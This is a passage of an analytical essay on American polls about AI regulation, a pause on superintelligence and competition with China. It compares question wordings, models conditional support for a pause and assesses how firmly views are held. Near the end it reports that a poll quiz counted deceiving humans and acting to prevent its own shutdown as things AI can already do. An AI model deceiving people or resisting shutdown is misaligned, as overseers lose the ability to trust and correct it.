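The result was much closer in a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research, which Napolitan News Service paid for. RMG Research asked voters whether it was riskier to leave AI companies under "limited government regulation" or to impose strict rules that "might allow countries like China" to take the world lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were not sure. For a random sample of this size, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

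A similar question that didn't mention China had a much more lopsided result. In April 2023, Ipsos asked 1,008 people whether "unchecked development of AI" or government regulation that slowed it was the bigger risk. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) reports that 75% chose unchecked development and 21% chose regulation. Mentioning China may account for part of the difference from the RMG survey, but "unchecked" also sounds more dangerous than "limited government regulation", and the surveys were three years apart.

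### Polls in which leadership came first

Two polls from May 2024 found more support for the competitive answer. Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant countries like China taking the lead. Dupont and colleagues report that 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development, even though "responsible" is a flattering word. People disagreed within both parties and all the demographic groups.

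Most of Public First's respondents also supported several rules for AI, such as making companies legally liable and requiring them to disclose details of their models. Their preference for being at the frontier of AI therefore did not reflect a general objection to regulation.

The second result comes from the survey for America's New Majority Project. After the opening question about limits, voters read that a slowdown at home could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader in AI. They were then asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent chose China becoming the leader, 36% chose rapid development at home, and 22% didn't know. Republicans saw China as the greater risk by 47% to 35%, while slightly more Democrats chose rapid development (41%) than China (37%).

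Voters in the survey next said how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and then answered the opening question again. This time 50% wanted limits, down from 66%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

America's New Majority Project describes this as 14% of Americans changing their minds in favour of rapid development. The 14 points are a net change, so more than 14% may have moved towards rapid development while others moved away from it. Support for limits fell 16 points, so at least about 24% of those who first wanted limits (16 ÷ 66) changed their answer within a few minutes.

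The change was largest among older voters. Among baby boomers and their elders, support for limits fell from 73% to 52%, but among Generation Z it went from 55% to 53%, well within the margin of error for a group of that size. This fits with older people caring more about national leadership.

The questions about China gave voters only one side's argument before they answered again. A real debate would also include the danger of AI escaping human control. Some voters may also have guessed from the repeated question that the pollster expected a different answer. Even so, voters still preferred limits by 50% to 33%, and America's New Majority Project acknowledges that rapid development "is still a minority position". People can evidently think Chinese leadership is the greater danger without concluding that America should develop AI as fast as it can.

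### What the wordings have in common

None of these questions includes a prediction that caution would certainly mean losing the lead. In the table, "assumed" means that respondents had to accept a loss if they chose the cautious option, as in "even if this meant". "Possible" means that the question used a word such as "might", "could" or "potentially".

| Source | Date | What caution gives up | Rival | Falling behind | Result |
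|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | May 2025 | Earlier breakthroughs | None | Not stated | 77% slow, 23% fast |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Rapid advancement | China and other nations | Not stated | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| TIME | June 2024 | Trying to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | Unnamed countries | Not stated | 75% careful in each party |
| Vox | September 2023 | American companies' position | China | Possible | 67% for restricting AI's power, 14% against |
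| Swartz | March 2025 | American companies' competitiveness | Unnamed | Assumed | Majority for stricter rules |
| Swartz | April 2026 | The US lead | China | Possible | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | World leadership | Countries like China | Possible | 43% see limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% strict regulation |
| America's New Majority Project | May 2024 | World leadership | China and its Communist Party | Possible | 36% see rapid development as the greater risk, 43% China leading |
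| Dupont and colleagues | May 2024 | The technological frontier | Countries like China | Assumed | 35% responsible development, 43% frontier |

Respondents favored caution by wide margins when the question did not say that the United States might fall behind. When it did, the results varied greatly. Among people who took a side, 83% chose the cautious answer in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 question, compared with 57% in the RMG survey, 46% in the survey for America's New Majority Project and 45% in Public First's.

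Where a question mentions falling behind may matter as much as how likely that loss sounds. The 2023 question presented it as a drawback of a proposal to limit AI. In the RMG survey and the two from May 2024, one of the two answers included Chinese leadership or staying at the frontier, so respondents could hardly overlook it. This is a guess based on a few polls that also differ in sponsors, samples and options. Two of them asked people to compare dangers instead of choosing a policy.

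A change in public mood can't explain all of the variation. The polls in which leadership came first took place in May 2024, and the AI Policy Institute found 75% support for caution only a month later. But opinion of AI has worsened since then, which may make people more likely to choose caution now. Napolitan News Service reports that in RMG's surveys, the share who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America fell from 48% in July 2025 to 39% in March 2026. If Public First repeated its question today, being at the frontier might not be the most popular answer.

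### Asking about a definite loss

A question about a definite loss would specify what the country gives up and for how long. For example, a pollster could ask whether people would still want strict safety rules if those rules would put China ahead of the United States in AI for ten years. The alternative should be equally specific, such as keeping the lead with weaker rules.

A better version would give random groups different chances of losing the lead, such as 10%, 50% and 100%. By the formula above, people choose the rules when *S* ÷ *L* is greater than *p*, so each group's result would show how many people value the rules enough to accept that chance. Only the 100% group would show how many value the rules more than the lead itself.

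Respondents might not believe that safety and leadership conflict, however. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,228 people which of two approaches they preferred for keeping America's lead over China. Export controls and security requirements to restrict China's progress were chosen by 45%, and subsidies and less regulation to speed up America's by 25% (AIPI, 2025). Many people seem to think a country can keep its lead without loosening its own rules.

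Some respondents may think the United States has no lead, since only 12% of Americans told Pew Research Center that their country was ahead of China. Someone who thinks China is already ahead could accept "ceding the lead" because they think there is nothing to give up, or reject it because they want to catch up. Pollsters should therefore also ask who respondents think is ahead, and compare the answers to both questions.

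### Whether any question tests a pause

The evidence that people put safety ahead of leadership is fairly strong for regulation. In most of the polls, more people favour safety, and support for leadership never exceeds 43% in the results above, even where it is higher than support for safety. The evidence is weaker on how much people would sacrifice. For instance, 80% favoured safety rules in Gallup's poll, but the question mentioned slower development and not losing to another country.

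None of these pollsters asked whether people would support a full pause on superintelligence if it meant losing the lead. Fox News asked about careful development, Axios Harris about companies going slowly and Change Research about stricter rules, all of which would let work on more powerful AI continue. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 question about restricting AI models' power comes closest, since a fixed limit would halt progress once models reached it. But Vox's report of the result doesn't specify the limit or a condition for lifting it.

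AIPI has asked directly about a halt, but without mentioning China. Its January 2025 poll proposed banning AI systems "larger than those currently in existence" until research had proved them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, but preferred safety mandates to the ban by 58% to 20%. AIPI's June 2026 poll, which used slightly different wording, found a similarly steep drop in support for a ban when voters had a milder option.

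Another question in the institute's June 2024 poll combined a halt with American leadership. TIME reports that 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Under the more popular option, the United States would use its lead to stop everyone, so voters could choose it without giving up that lead. Colson told TIME that stopping AI development "is not seen as an option".

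A halt may also be much harder to defend than regulation when opponents bring up competition. Navigator Research tested two replies to the argument that building more data centres would boost the economy, create jobs and help the country "stay competitive with countries like China". A reply that favoured building with protections for consumers and the environment beat the argument by 44 points, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by only four. Data centres raise local concerns about energy and costs that a pause on superintelligence does not, so the gap could be different for AI itself.

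A pause on superintelligence could win more public support than a ban on all new models, because it would leave most of the AI industry free to compete. But it could win less support than safety rules, because a rival that built superintelligence first might gain far more than a commercial advantage. To find out, pollsters would have to ask whether American companies should hold off on building superintelligence until it is proven safe, even if China builds it first.

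## Support that depends on what other countries do

Some people may want a pause only if rival countries also stop. They could sincerely tell one pollster that they support a pause and another that they want their country to lead.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that only the United States and China can build superintelligence, and that each country either pauses or continues. One American might value the four possible outcomes like this, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best):

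| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 10 | 0 |
| United States continues | 6 | 3 |

This person likes a joint pause best, because then nobody builds a machine that might escape control. If only China pauses, the danger remains, but the United States has a lead and so has time to be careful. If neither pauses, both countries rush. The worst outcome is an American pause that China ignores, because the danger remains and China gains the advantage.

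When a pollster asks this person about a pause, they may picture both countries stopping and compare that with the present race. They value the joint pause at 10 and the race at 3, so they support the pause. When a pollster asks whether American leadership is important, they may picture China continuing to race. They would rather compete (3) than stop alone (0), so they say leadership is important. Both answers are truthful and follow from the same ranking, but the person assumed something different about China's actions each time.

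### How likely a joint pause has to be

In practice nobody knows in advance what China would do. Let *q* be the probability that China pauses, and suppose that it does not depend on what the United States does. An American pause is then worth 10*q* on average, because it is worth 10 if China pauses and nothing if it doesn't. Continuing is worth 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 3*q*. Pausing is the better choice only if

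10*q* > 3 + 3*q*, which means *q* > 3/7, or about 43%

If there is a 30% chance that China pauses, pausing is worth 3 and continuing is worth 3.9. If the chance is 60%, pausing is worth 6 and continuing is worth 4.8. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about a pause because one thinks China is more likely to pause.

Pausing alone is 3 worse than racing (3 − 0), and a joint pause is 4 better than continuing while China pauses (10 − 6). The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of both, or 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7.

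A person who fears superintelligence more has a lower threshold. In the example, suppose the person comes to think that superintelligence would probably be a disaster even if Americans built it. The value of continuing might fall from 6 to 2 if China pauses, and from 3 to 1 if it doesn't. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or about 11%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that there is more room for cooperation as the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI rises.

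Verification, or checking whether a country is keeping its promise, also lowers the threshold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and finds that each still has an incentive to advance secretly, so an agreement holds only while each has time to respond to the other's secret advance. If inspectors could catch China early enough for the United States to restart its own work, an American pause that China broke might be worth 2 instead of 0. With the other values unchanged, the threshold would fall from 43% to 20%.

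Other people would never want America to pause without an enforceable agreement, however likely China was to stop. Suppose someone scores the outcomes 10 if only China pauses, 6 if both countries pause, 3 if neither does, and 0 if only America does. This person would prefer that America continue whether or not China paused, but would also prefer an enforceable treaty to a race. They could honestly support "a pause" if they took it to mean a treaty, and oppose any American law that imposed a pause without binding China.

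### The condition most polls leave out

Most poll questions about a pause don't specify whether other countries would join it. FLI's question about an "immediate pause" made proof of safety the condition for ending it, but set no condition about rivals. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed with a statement about what "AI companies" should not build, but the statement didn't specify any countries.

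A more recent example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

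An act of Congress can't stop a laboratory in China, so the bill would have the United States pause whether or not other countries do. But the proposal, as Common Dreams describes it, doesn't mention other countries. Some of the 68% may have accepted that China would continue, while others may have assumed that China would pause too or may not have thought about China at all.

Views about who should make decisions on AI are weak evidence that some people picture countries acting together. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) poll, international scientific organisations were among the three most popular choices to determine how advanced AI develops, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth.

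Questions about leadership in AI also don't specify what other countries would do, but respondents have more reason to imagine rivals continuing to develop it. Most Americans in Gallup's survey believed a global competition had already begun. Even among Republicans, who were more confident than Democrats, only 17% told Pew Research Center that the United States was ahead of China.

### Weapons that other countries build first

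In 2025 research with SCSP, Gallup directly tested whether support depends on what other countries do, though for autonomous weapons and not superintelligence. These weapons use AI to operate without direct human control. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported American development of such weapons for conflicts with other countries and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

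Opinion therefore shifted from a plurality against the weapons to a majority in favor, as the four-outcome model would predict. People who changed their answer wanted their country to hold back as long as others did, but to compete once others started.

But most people's answers probably did not depend on other countries. If nobody became less willing to build the weapons because rivals had them, the 39% who supported them at first and the 32% who opposed them in the second case gave the same answer both times, for a total of 71%. Support rose by 14 points, or about one adult in seven.

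A shift of that size could still decide whether a pause has majority support. If opposition to building superhuman AI fell by the same 16 points as opposition to autonomous weapons, FLI's 64% would become 48%. The real change could be smaller, because an autonomous weapon mainly threatens the enemy, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. That gives people less reason to match a rival. The change could also be larger, because the side that controlled a superintelligence might gain a much greater advantage than any single weapon offers.

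Fear of foreign governments may have made people more willing to match their weapons. Vigers and Lall also report that 87% of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

### An experiment on the arms race with China

An older experiment tested whether messages about a race with China change what Americans want. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, describe a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov carried out for them from 6 to 14 June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. YouGov then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

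- **Control.** These people read nothing more.
- **Nationalism.** These people read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more, so that the United States stayed ahead of China. A quotation from a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- **War risks.** These people read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that accidents could include rapid escalation with nuclear weapons. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned in a quotation that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
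- **Common humanity.** These people read the same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could serve the good of the world if people managed it properly.

Each person then said how far they agreed with two statements, presented in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, and did not include a halt.

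| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect, and only on investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27%, but the share who agreed fell by three percentage points. The 27% probably refers to the fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Without the people who answered "I don't know", that average fell from about 0.62 in the control group to 0.43, because fewer people agreed strongly and more disagreed.

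Even this effect may not be reliable. The war-risks and common-humanity groups read the same warning and differed only in the quotation, yet support for investment fell in only one group. Musk's words may have been more frightening than Hawking's, or the difference may be partly due to chance, since there were six comparisons with the control group.

People who wanted to cooperate with China were about as likely as others to want more investment in military AI. The Center for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, reports a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. In the war-risks group, the correlation was −0.12.

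Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29% of those who wanted cooperation wanted more investment too. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation so close to zero, which implies a share of around half. The 29% would make more sense as a share of all respondents.

Conditional preferences could explain why so many people accepted both statements. A person might want to cooperate if China is willing, and to invest in case it isn't. But the experiment can't confirm this, because it never varied what participants read about China's actions. All four groups read that both countries were already investing billions, so nobody had a reason to imagine China stopping. Participants also responded by agreeing or disagreeing with each statement, and some people agree automatically.

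### Whether Americans expect China to cooperate

In the four-outcome example, a person needs to think there is at least a 43% chance that China will pause. The same 2018 survey asked people how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on several problems. The average estimate was 48% for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values. For a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which is closer to a pause because both sides would have to give something up, the published answers average about 43%.

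Those estimates are more than eight years old, and agreeing to cooperate is easier than keeping a promise not to build something valuable. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 participants, reports much lower numbers for an actual pause. Participants put the chance of a mutual and robust US–China pause at 13%, or 19% when given a scenario about a national conflict driven by AI. The sample is too small to show what the public expects. But anyone who held the values in the example and gave a joint pause a 13% or 19% chance would want the United States to continue.

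Many Americans also doubt that China would keep an agreement it signed. A May 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements limiting AI. The share was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. Only 4% of respondents trusted the party a great deal, though 16% of Generation Z did.

The sponsor's interest in the Chinese threat may have raised distrust. Voters had just read its warning about Chinese leadership in AI, and the question named the party instead of the country. The question also asked about trust without mentioning inspections. A voter who distrusts Beijing could still support a pause with strong verification, just as people can sign a contract with someone they distrust if they can check the work.

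### International standards without China

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a proposal for the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. Voters read supporters' argument that dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control cross borders, and that coordinating with allies would stop companies moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read opponents' warning that such agreements could slow American progress while adversaries like China "continue developing AI without restrictions".

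The AI Policy Institute found that 55% supported the proposal, 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure. Support was 60% among independents, 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. Republicans still favoured shared standards by 16 points after reading the argument about China.

The opponents' warning described the case in the four-outcome model where America and its allies restrain themselves and China doesn't. Most voters accepted the standards anyway. Some may not have believed the warning, and others may have thought that safety standards would do little to slow American companies. The international proposal was somewhat less popular than a formal domestic safety review, which 65% supported in the same poll. If support for safety rules depended mainly on other countries taking part, we might expect the international proposal to have been more popular, although sharing standards with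 allies doesn't guarantee that China will join.

### Newer experiments on national and international rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested preferences for national and international rules with a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. They ran the experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 2,012 participants in the United States. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

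Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. This is some evidence against the idea that they want safety only if other countries accept the same rules. But the average may hide two opposing groups, with people who value joint restraint choosing international rules and people who distrust foreign influence choosing national ones.

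The proposals also left out what countries outside an agreement would do. A better test would be to use the same data to compare how much people prefer safety under international rules with how much they prefer it under national ones. If people worry that their country would be the only one to hold back, safety should add more to a proposal's appeal when the rules are international.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found both competitive and cooperative views in the same American sample. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed possible Chinese dominance very unfavourably. But when they chose among six kinds of organisation to govern AI, including the US government and private companies, they preferred multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business. Someone who would rather have common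 rules, but wants to win if there is a race, could give all of these answers.

Neither study varied whether a pause was joint or unilateral, or whether anyone could check compliance. An experiment could vary both by describing the same pause on superintelligence to four random groups. The first would read that only the United States would pause, the second that China had also promised to pause, and the third that inspectors could verify China's promise. The fourth would read nothing about other countries, as in most polls. If support in the fourth group matched support in the second and third, people probably assume a joint pause when a poll doesn't mention other countries. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.4 points between two groups.

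### Leading in order to restrain others

Some people may want their country to lead because they think a leading country is better able to bring about a joint pause. The United States could offer access to its technology to countries that accept limits, or withhold advanced chips from those that refuse. With a lead, it could also pause for a while without falling behind.

In the four-outcome example, suppose there is a 30% chance that China will pause if the two countries are level, and a 60% chance if the United States has a clear lead that it can use to bargain. The person would want to continue in the first case and pause in the second, so they would want to lead first and pause later.

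The best evidence comes from a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, in which 50% wanted to use America's advantage to stop any country, including the US, from building powerful AI, and 23% wanted to use it to outpace China. The remaining 27% chose neither. In the same poll, according to TIME, 63% thought exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal, and 14% disagreed. Keeping models from China would help preserve the American lead that the more popular option depends on.

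The question made this option sound easier than it would be, because American regulators can't enforce safety rules in a Chinese laboratory. Preventing any country from building powerful AI might take sanctions, sabotage or a treaty, and voters could support some of these and oppose others. The wording also implied that the United States had an advantage it could use, but few Americans now believe it has one.

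Seeking a lead in order to bargain for a joint pause could backfire. American companies may have to develop AI faster to gain a large enough lead, which brings superintelligence closer. China could also read an American sprint as an attempt to win and become less willing to stop. If the sprint cut the chance of a Chinese pause from 30% to 10%, people who supported it to secure a joint pause would have made that pause less likely.

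### People who want restraint whatever rivals do

Some people support restraint regardless of what rivals do. In the survey for America's New Majority Project, 50% of voters still wanted limits on American AI after considering the threat from China, and 74% did not trust China's ruling party to keep an agreement. At least 24% of voters, nearly half of those who still wanted limits, must therefore have held both views. They may have had mild rules in mind, but their support did not depend on China complying.

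Some people support limits on AI even when a poll names falling behind China as a downside, including the majority for stricter rules that Swartz reports. Gallup found that 32% opposed American autonomous weapons even if other countries had them first. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Los Angeles Times that she could not understand a policy of "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

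Such people value the four outcomes differently. Someone might give a joint pause 10, a pause by China alone 4, a pause by America alone 3 and a race 0. For them, an American pause is the better choice whether China pauses (10 against 4) or continues (3 against 0). This ranking makes sense if they think two countries racing to build superintelligence are much more likely to cause a disaster than one country working without pressure. It also makes sense if they think building superintelligence is wrong even when others do it, just as some pacifists refuse to fight even when attacked.

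If people would support a pause whatever other countries do, and also call American leadership important, different assumptions about China in each question can't explain their answers. They may want to lead in less dangerous kinds of AI, or care about leadership but less than about safety. The people most likely to hold this view of a pause are the 30% in FLI's poll who said nobody should ever build superhuman AI, because "nobody" includes other countries and "ever" leaves no obvious room for a change of mind if one of them goes ahead.

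## How strongly the views are held

In a 2024 survey, support for limits on AI fell by 16 points within minutes when voters answered the opening question again after being asked about China. People who change their answers that quickly may not hold firm views. If they have thought little about superintelligence or national leadership, they may answer each question based on whatever it brings to mind. A question about uncontrollable machines prompts different thoughts from a question about China, so the two answers need not be consistent.

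### Answers without settled views

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey in which the same people answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers each time. On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on the question and that most others answered almost at random.

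Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that much of this inconsistency came from vague questions, which even someone with a real opinion may answer differently on different days.

John Zaller's explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) falls between these two. He argued that most people hold conflicting thoughts about a political issue and answer from the ones that come to mind at that moment. Their answers depend on recent news and the wording of the question, but they are not random.

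A simple model shows how this could create two majorities. Suppose three thoughts come to mind, each with probability *p* of favouring a proposal, and the person goes with the majority of the three. The chance that they support the proposal is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If their thoughts are evenly balanced, *p* is 50% and the chance of support is also 50%. If the question's wording raises *p* to 60%, the chance of support rises to about 65%. In a population of such people, a majority of about 65% would support a pause when the question mentioned danger, and a majority of the same size would support national leadership when the question mentioned rivals. About 42% (65% × 65%) would support both without ever having compared the two goals.

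Researchers usually tell firm answers from weak ones by measuring attitude strength. In 1995 the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined strong attitudes as those that last, resist attack, and affect what people think and do. To measure strength, researchers ask people how important an issue is to them and how certain they are, and check whether their answer stays the same over time and when they hear counter-arguments.

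### Importance

In AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, about eight in ten adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, and slightly under half gave the same ratings to competing with countries like China. Competition came last among the six priorities that the Los Angeles Times lists, which also include economic growth and limiting environmental harm. Still, these shares imply that at least about a quarter of adults rated both control and competition highly.

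Support for human control is also less partisan than support for competition. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave human control high priority, but that competition mattered more to Republicans.

These ratings are a limited measure of how strongly people hold their views. AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritise, not how much each issue matters to respondents personally. Keeping AI under human control is also a much broader aim than pausing superintelligence, and someone could consider control vital but believe that ordinary safety rules would secure it.

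A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026 also found strong feeling on the side of caution. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% very urgent. In Pew's June survey, only 22% called American leadership extremely important and 21% very important. The top answer was almost twice as common for regulation, though the samples differ and urgency is not the same as importance. In RAND's survey, however, 37% of respondents gave leadership the highest possible score, which is much closer to the 40% for regulation.

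### Certainty

People seem unsure about the facts of the competition with China. In Pew Research Center's survey, 33% could not say which country was more advanced in AI. People can want their country to lead without knowing whether it does, so this figure doesn't show that their wish is weak. Pew's question on the importance of leadership can't show that either, because "not sure" was not an answer option.

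The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI's likely effects in 13 areas over the next ten years. They were least sure about China, with 30% giving no view, compared with 10% for medical research. The center's August report calls this area "U.S. competition with China", but its first report calls it "relations between the United States and China". If respondents saw the earlier wording, many may have been unsure about diplomacy rather than about who would win.

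On caution, the share of people who are unsure varies by question. In Verasight's poll on a temporary pause, 17% were not sure, and about 10% of the AI Policy Institute's voters neither agreed nor disagreed that companies should hold back from smarter-than-human AI. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about the right amount, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. People may be confident that they want more regulation and much less confident about how to bring it about, though the differences could also reflect how visibly each question offered "not sure".

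A low rate of undecided answers is therefore a poor guide to conviction. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose a side on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination and about six in ten Republicans preferred independence, so many partisans had some basis for their choice. Independents split 50–50, which could reflect either guessing or firm views that were evenly divided.

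### Stability

Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice. It did not ask about a pause or American leadership, but the answers to its other questions show how settled opinion on AI is. The correlations in the table compare each person's two answers to the same question. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second, and 0 would mean that it did not help predict the second.

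| Question | February–March | June–July | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 0.55 |
| AI's effect on the US over 10 years will be negative | 42% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | Not published |
| Used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% | 16% | 0.66 |

Many people could have changed their answer on regulation even though the total stayed steady. The share choosing "too little" was 65% in the first wave and 68% in the second, so as few as 3% of people may have changed their answer. But the totals would be the same if all 35% who first gave another answer switched to "too little" and 32% switched away from it. In that case, 67% would have changed their answer, and only 33% would have said "too little" both times.

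Random answers could also produce steady totals. Suppose every respondent had a two-in-three chance of saying "too little" each time, whatever they had said before. The total would stay at about 67%, even though 44% of people would change their answer from one wave to the next. Repeated majorities therefore do not by themselves show that the same people continue to hold the view.

The published correlations suggest that people's opinions on AI are far from random. Answers about AI's effect on the country were almost as consistent (0.64) as people's reports of how often they used it (0.66), which is a question about their own behaviour. If nobody's real opinion changed in those four months, about 64% of the variation in answers about AI's effect came from lasting differences between people, and the rest was noise. But the 0.64 covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, probably because it leaves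 out those who were not sure in either wave. Those people are likely to have the least settled views, so the figure for the whole public may be lower.

Respondents' views on regulation also tended to match their expectations of AI. In the first wave, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Converse treated such links between opinions as a sign that people had thought about an issue, and a gap of 40 points would be very unlikely if most respondents were guessing. Oddly, 12% of the most pessimistic group said the government had regulated AI too much, three times the share among the most optimistic, though some of these pessimists may have misread the question.

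Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%, while mild opposition fell slightly. Random changes in people's answers mostly cancel out, so a shift this large in one direction probably reflects real persuasion. Views on AI policy can evidently change and harden quickly once an issue becomes prominent. Support for a pause or for national leadership could change in the same way if there were a major campaign about either.

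Annenberg's survey has only two waves, so it can't distinguish changes of mind from random variation in answers. A third wave would allow Converse's test, which compares how closely answers match across one interval and across two.

### Resistance to the other side's argument

Support for caution may be less resistant to counter-arguments than support for leadership. Questions about China cut support for limits by 16 points in the 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, while the war-risks message in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment cut support for investment in military AI by only three. But the two tests were not equally hard, because Zhang and Dafoe's statement already mentioned that investment might worsen the arms race. People who feared an arms race could reject the statement even without the extra warning.

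FLI's poll provides some evidence that people can accept a good argument for building superhuman AI and still oppose building it for now. In Bryson Gillette's results, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, while 64% said nobody should build it yet, or ever. At least 31% of respondents must therefore have given both answers.

### Knowledge

In FLI's poll, caution was more common among people who knew more about AI, judging by a 16-item quiz on current AI capabilities. High scorers got 12–16 items right, moderate scorers 8–11 and low scorers 0–7. Weak views are often a sign that people know little about an issue, and supporters of faster development could argue that the public fears AI because it does not understand it. The poll result is evidence against that argument.

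| Response | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build superhuman AI, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 49% | 64% | 72% |
| Go ahead under normal business processes or faster | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Potential human extinction is a good reason not to build it | 48% | 65% | 79% |
| Competing with other countries is a good reason to build it | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to build expert-level AI | 68% | 83% | 91% |

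Caution was 23 points more common among high scorers than among low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to have thought about AI's long-term effects, yet 70% of low scorers were concerned about those effects. Their concern looks like the kind of weak attitude Zaller described, but low scorers were only 15% of the sample and the least cautious of the three groups.

The quiz is still an imperfect measure of knowledge. It included AI's ability to deceive humans and to act to prevent its own shutdown, two dangers FLI campaigns on, and the pollster counted both as things AI can already do. People who believe AI can do these things have more reason to want a halt, so the quiz partly measured worry. Those two items alone could raise a respondent's score from 10 correct answers to 12, moving them from the moderate knowledge group to the high one.

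Low scores may also come from careless answers. Only 68% of low scorers called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, though few people object to curing diseases. If some of them clicked at random, they would have failed the quiz and made the group look less cautious than its attentive members were. Education and age could also explain part of the pattern, since 53% of high scorers had been to college and 47% were 55 or older.

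Self-rated knowledge gives the opposite result. Among people who favoured going ahead with superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of opponents said they had none or only a basic understanding. But self-described experts resemble low scorers in other ways. Thirty-six percent of them expected something to prevent the development of superhuman AI, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers, so some may have overestimated what they know.

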